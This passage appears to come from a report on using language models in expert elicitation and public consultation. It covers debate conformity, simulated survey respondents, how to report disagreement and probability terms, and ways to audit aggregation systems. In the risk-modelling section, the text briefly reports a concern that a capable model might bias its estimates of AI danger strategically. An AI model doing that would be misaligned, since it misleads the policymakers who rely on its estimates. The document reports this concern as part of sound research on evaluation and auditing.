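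Experiments suggest that language models are strongly influenced by how many other panellists hold a view. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether computer programs were correct. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. These figures come from 291 programs, about half the original set, and the excluded programs were more often contested.

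Only part of this was herding. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other answers, unanimity rose 80% as much as when they saw them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, saw a similar effect with five copies of GPT-4o, which changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when reconsidering alone. When copies that had kept their answer were then shown what the others had chosen, they switched to another copy's answer 29% of the time. Full debate made individual copies more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time with either method, and debate used 57% more text.

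Resistance to a mistaken majority also depends on the model. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), two stronger models that faced a wrong majority ended with the right answer in 30% and 34% of cases, and a weaker one in only 3.6%. Most of the models in these debate studies are old, so the rates for current models may differ. An operator can check them by comparing the models' answers after debate with second answers given privately.

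### Simulated members of the public

Models that play members of the public tend to be too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones in three surveys. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated, and party allegiance explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. For example, a real supporter of public spending may oppose a flood barrier that would spoil her view, while a simulated one is more likely to hold all the expected opinions.

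Making the answers more random restores variety but doesn't make the simulated respondents realistic. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again ten days later. With added randomness, simulated respondents appeared to change their minds roughly twice as often, which a city could mistake for a shift in public opinion.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports that simulated respondents were more varied when the model received a person's actual answers to other survey questions than when it received only demographic details. This may be useful for estimating a skipped answer, but nobody has such data on residents who never responded. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which presents its own survey simulator, warns that synthetic answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

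### The case for and against simulated panels

The obvious argument for simulated panels is that they are quick and cheap. GPT-5.1 repeated the ice-sheet study in about 24 minutes for about $17, and Opus 4.1 did so in about 13 minutes for about $74. An analyst can also rerun a question with different evidence or wording, which is useful, as the ransom question shows.

Language models can also update estimates quickly, which is attractive, but the updates may not be good. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after the ice-sheet study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The new data showed each ice sheet within 0.2 mm of its earlier trend, with margins of error larger than the differences. A lower estimate may be reasonable if the experts had expected melting to speed up by then, but nobody can say whether a few years near the trend justify cutting an estimate for 2300 by a fifth,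 and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that they do.

The main argument against replacing human panellists with language models is that a simulated panel brings no independent evidence. An engineer who maintains a harbour gauge may know that it sticks in high winds, even if nobody has written that down. A model has only the briefing and its training data, and running it a thousand times adds no observations. If that data includes the human experts' own papers, averaging the model's estimate with theirs counts the same evidence twice.

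Simulated panels also cannot legitimately represent the public. Residents will live behind the barrier and pay for it, and they can complain or vote the council out. Using a model in their place would not give them a say in the decision, even if it predicted their votes perfectly.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report similar doubts from a workshop of 22 experts. Some participants liked the idea of simulated experts because few people know both AI and fields such as cybersecurity or biological weapons, and their time is expensive. Others worried about the lack of evidence that the method works. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is circular, and that a more capable model might bias its answers strategically. Policymakers may also distrust a model's estimate even when it is as accurate as a person's.

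Their September 2026 paper leaves several questions open:

- In which fields and scenarios are simulated experts valid, and how can anyone calibrate them when the true answers are unknown?
- How much do estimates depend on the model, and how much on the prompt?
- Can methods that use a model to draft a starting probability distribution, which human experts then refine, work for AI risks?
- Can skilled general forecasters replace or supplement specialists on highly technical questions?

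Jackson and colleagues give comparing models a higher priority than comparing prompts. The results from Scalable Delphi support this, since changing the model shifted estimates more than changing the persona did.

### Helping a human panel instead

Most of these objections are weaker when models assist a human panel. Before the experts meet, an analyst could put each draft question to several models and look for clusters in their first answers. This would have exposed the ambiguity in the ransom question for a few dollars. The models' numbers can't anchor the experts if the analyst doesn't share them.

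A facilitator can also use a model to challenge the experts' reasons. After an expert has saved a private estimate, the model could generate questions about what evidence would change it, or flag that two experts seem to be estimating different quantities. The facilitator should check any new fact before passing it on, and leave the model's own estimate out of the panel's average.

Using a language model to fill gaps is riskier, because its estimates then enter the result. Suppose a flood model needs 200 numbers and the experts have time to estimate 60. They could estimate the 40 that affect the result most and 20 drawn at random from the other 160, while the language model estimates all 160. The 20 numbers estimated by both would show how far the language model differs from the experts on numbers of that kind, though not which of them is right. If the differences are large, the analyst can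 ask the experts for more of the numbers or widen the language model's ranges.

When the city wants the public's views, it should use a model only to suggest arguments to put to real residents, and it shouldn't include simulated residents in the count.

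## Reporting disagreement and testing the system

A policymaker who receives only a combined estimate or a group statement can't see how much people disagreed or what they disagreed about. The final report should therefore keep the main results of each earlier step. The table shows what such a report might contain for the flood barrier. The water levels come from the seven experts in the Delphi example, and the other details are invented.

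| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question as asked | What will be the highest water level at the harbour gauge, in metres, between the start of 2027 and the end of 2056? |
| Who answered | 7 of the 10 experts invited: 4 hydrologists and 3 engineers |
| First answers | 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.6, 6.5 (median 4.8) |
| Final answers | 4.4, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.6, 5.6 (median 4.8) |
| Main reasons | Higher: a surge reached 5.1 metres at the next harbour. Lower: a sandbar weakens surges before they reach the gauge. |
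| Minority position | 1 of 7 first expected more than 6 metres, because the sandbar is eroding |
| Value judgments | Of 1,000 residents sampled at random, 540 wanted waterfront owners to pay half, 380 wanted all taxpayers to pay, and 80 had no view |

If the report gave only the final answers, readers wouldn't learn that one expert first expected 6.5 metres, which matters to a city considering a 6-metre barrier. The report should also give each expert's 90% range, the combined range and the rule that produced it. The residents' preferences have their own row so that readers don't mistake a majority vote for evidence about the sea.

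When a system reports the size of a minority in an open consultation, it should give both the number of people who made a submission and the number who wrote their own argument. For example, it could tell the council that "312 submissions mentioned the mudflat, and 280 of those were copies of one letter."

Every reason in the report should come from a submission, because a model that fills gaps from its own knowledge may favour one side. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, had language models comment on proposed US regulations and compared the results with real public comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched what people had written. For most models, agreement was highest with government commenters (up to 68% of claims shared) and lowest with labour unions (as little as 26%). The models were writing their own comments, so a summary of real ones may be less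 skewed. Links to the original text let readers check that each reason came from a submission. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that does this for the 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on digital fairness, linking each extracted claim to its source paragraph.

### Why words need numbers beside them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses a fixed vocabulary for probabilities.

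| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", expresses confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. A report on a panel similarly needs to distinguish the level of agreement among experts ("most experts agree") from the probability of the event ("likely").

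Many readers don't interpret the words as the IPCC intends. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each conveyed. One sentence called more frequent heat waves "very likely". According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority answered above 90%, and most answered around 70%. People also overestimated the low probabilities, so their answers were generally too close to 50%.

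FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of the roughly 10,000 participants interpreted the terms as the IPCC does. The figure rose to 40% when the numerical ranges appeared with the words. The improvement was largest for the most extreme terms, for which the share of correct readings doubled. Even with the numbers, most readers still got the meaning wrong.

The misreading could change a decision. Suppose the engineers write that the barrier will "very likely" hold in a storm that would otherwise cause £2 billion of damage. They mean the chance of failure is at most 10%, so the expected damage is at most £200 million. A councillor who takes "very likely" to mean a 70% chance would put the expected damage at £600 million.

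Words are still useful for readers who find numbers hard to interpret. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC let authors put a narrower range beside the word where the evidence allows, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". An aggregation system could do the same by using code to insert the panel's number next to a term from a published list, without letting the model change either.

Word choice can also matter when the probability is low. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) criticise the IPCC's preference for "unlikely" over positive terms such as "a small probability". "The barrier is unlikely to fail" draws attention to the chance that it will hold, while "there is a small probability (5%) that the barrier will fail" reminds people who have to plan for a failure that one could happen.

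### A worked audit with known answers

A clear report can still be wrong, so the operator has to test the system that produced it. The most direct test is to ask the system questions whose answers the auditor knows but the system could not have seen. Before the test, the auditor should write down which results would count as failure.

Suppose a system gives 90% ranges for 10 known quantities, and 6 of them contain the true value. If the ranges were honest, meaning that each had a 90% chance of containing the truth, the probability of 6 or fewer successes would be

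Σ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.013, summing over k from 0 to 6

or about 1.3%. The auditor can conclude that the ranges are probably too narrow and that the city shouldn't rely on them as 90% ranges.

The auditor can't conclude that the system's ranges contain the truth 60% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 26% to 88%, so the system could be slightly or badly overconfident. If 30 of 50 ranges had contained the truth, the interval would be 45% to 74%.

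A ten-question test will also miss many faulty systems. The table shows how often systems with different true success rates would fail tests of three lengths. Each test has a pass mark that an honest system would fall below about 1% of the time.

| Questions | Fails if this many ranges or fewer contain the truth | Honest system (90%) fails | 80% system fails | 60% system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
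| 10 | 6 | 1.3% | 12% | 62% |
| 50 | 39 | 0.9% | 42% | over 99% |
| 100 | 82 | 1.0% | 73% | over 99% |

A pass on 10 questions is therefore weak evidence that the ranges are well calibrated. These figures assume independent questions. A failure is also weaker evidence of poor calibration if it is the worst result of many. If an auditor tested 20 well-calibrated systems this way, the chance that at least one would fail is about 23%.

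The direction of the misses may suggest a cause, but four misses are too few to establish one. If all four true values lay above the ranges, the system might be guessing too low. But even if misses were equally likely in either direction, all four would fall on the same side one time in eight. More questions would settle this and also let the auditor use Cooke's calibration score.

To find out which part of the system is at fault, the auditor can combine the panel's original answers in ordinary code and count how many of the resulting ranges contain the truth on the same 10 questions. If 9 do, the language model has probably narrowed the ranges while processing them. If only 6 do, the panel or the combination rule is at fault.

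A system can give good central estimates but poor ranges, as the simulated panels tested by Lorenz and Fritz did. Testing a system on questions with known answers cannot show whether it represents people's preferences fairly.

### Shuffling the submissions

In the remaining tests, the auditor changes the input or the model and checks whether the output changes. A language model may write different summaries of the same input, so the auditor first needs to run the unchanged input several times to see how much the output varies by itself.

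For the order test, the auditor runs the same submissions through the system in, say, 20 random orders. The system fails if the summaries differ clearly more between orders than between repeated runs of one order, or if a point appears more often when the submission containing it comes early.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, ran a small version of this test on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model wrote neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles on abortion. Each set contained one article supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, and was given to the model in all six possible orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in this similarity, a modest effect, and had no significant effect on shared wording or factual consistency. The model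 is no longer current. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, described earlier, found that order made no meaningful difference in its tests.

Shuffling the submissions once randomizes which one benefits from this bias but doesn't remove it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that the first piece of evidence still dominated two open models' answers after shuffling. When the evidence reflected different perspectives, the first of up to six pieces accounted for about 47% of the influence. An operator could combine the results from many orders, or have the model tag each submission in a separate call.

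A system can pass this test and still be unfair. If it leaves out the mudflat in every order, the summaries will agree perfectly.

### Adding near-duplicates

In this test, the auditor adds 50 lightly edited copies of one submission and runs the system again. The correct result depends on the output's purpose. A count of supporters should rise by 50, because 50 residents who sign the same letter are still 50 people. The list of arguments and any factual estimate should stay the same, because the copies contain no new evidence.

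No published trial seems to have added copies to a public consultation and measured the effect on an AI summary. The closest evidence concerns factual claims. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims in them were true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

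| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reworded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, and its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. But it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently.

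An auditor should therefore add reworded copies as well as exact ones. Software that looks for similar text may miss the reworded ones. Metales and colleagues found that their detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. If a campaign's supporters ask a chatbot to rephrase its letter, their versions could also get past such a filter.

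Instructions to the model are also only a partial remedy. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repeated information swayed models even when it had no named source, and that prompting them to consider the sources weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Telling a model to count each source only once can make its answer worse. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models three reports from each of two sources, with a known probability that each report was right. When the errors in a source's reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction, but with it they ignored useful reports and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent, but more accurate when each source's reports always agreed.

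The duplicate test works because the auditor made the copies and knows they add no information. It can't show whether two similar submissions from real residents share a source or reflect separate experiences of the same flood.

### Planting a minority view

To test whether the system leaves out minority views, the auditor adds a known number of submissions expressing one such view to a copy of the consultation. For example, 20 of 1,000 submissions might warn that the closed barrier would trap the lifeboat in the harbour. People should write these in their own words, so that the system can't treat them as one campaign. The auditor also runs the system without them, in case the lifeboat appears in the output anyway.

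A one-page summary can't include every view held by 2% of people, so the operator has to decide beforehand what share of people must hold a view for it to appear in the summary, and what share for it to appear in the full list of themes. The system fails if it omits a view above the threshold more often than the operator agreed to accept, or misreports the share of people who hold it. Even if the lifeboat appears in all 20 runs, the true omission rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the test with 5, 10 and 50 submissions would show roughly where views start to disappear.

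There seems to be no published trial of this exact test on a consultation system. The closest is the benchmark in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which used software to identify unusual opinions already in the data. Across ten topics, these opinions scored on average 0.036 lower for representation, a far larger gap than the one between random groups.

Few of the unusual opinions came from people who thought they were in a minority. The two sets overlapped by less than 10% on the two topics where the researchers compared them. People who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly about common concerns, while the unusual opinions included a claim that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. An auditor should therefore plant both a hesitant version of a familiar view and a confident version of a rare one. These tests can't show how the system treats a view that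 the auditor didn't think of.

### Changing the base model

Rerunning the analysis with another company's model shows how much the result depends on the choice of model. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument.

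All four models were over 90% accurate at identifying support and opposition when checked against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. But when the models could choose their own themes, all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of comments. Giving them a list of 17 categories written by nutrition experts raised that to 29.9%. Even with the list, their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%.

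Some of this disagreement is reasonable. When one shop worker wrote that stocking rules would cause fresh food to spoil, the models' labels included "small store burden" and "inventory waste", and both fit. Najera and colleagues warn that a fixed list can hide such differences without resolving them. They propose sending comments to human readers when the models disagree.

Differences between labels matter less if they don't change the overall findings. In *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) tested Consult, the British government's tool, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Its tags scored 0.76 out of 1 for agreement with the expert reviewers' tags, yet the tool and the reviewers ranked the themes almost identically. A sensible rule is therefore to fail the system if switching models changes something the council would act on, such as whether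 cost or safety is the most common concern.

This test can't show which model is right, and models that agree may share an error. To judge accuracy, an auditor needs people who have tagged a sample without seeing any model's output. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute used this blind design to test their Consultation Analysis Tool, and also ran a live pilot in which reviewers could see and amend the tool's work. Scores from the blind design are the better guide to accuracy, because the reviewers can't anchor on the tool's answers.

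### Asking participants about their own views

Unlike an outside auditor, the people who wrote the submissions can judge whether the summary states their view as they meant it. The auditor sends the summary to a random sample of them, along with their original text, and asks whether the summary represents their view fairly and what is missing.

The operator should set a minimum for each major group as well as for the whole sample. Suppose 80% of 200 owners and 55% of 200 renters say the summary represents them fairly. The overall figure of about 68% might look acceptable even though the gap between the groups is far too large to be due to chance.

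The test can't show whether the summary is fair to other people or factually correct. A resident may approve of a summary because it exaggerates support for her side. People who felt ignored may also be less likely to reply, so the auditor should report the response rate for each group.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* came close to this design by having 4,500 people each write an opinion and rate how well an AI summary reflected it. The summaries were based on other people's opinions, so the ratings show whether a summary covered views like the rater's, but not whether it distorted what the rater wrote. Ordinary language models were poor substitutes for the human raters, since the correlation between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4.

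The operator has to ask participants directly, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they are satisfied. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 HABERMOLT users had ever revised an opinion their agent wrote, although the platform emails users each week about something the agent has done. The other 83 may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have read them.
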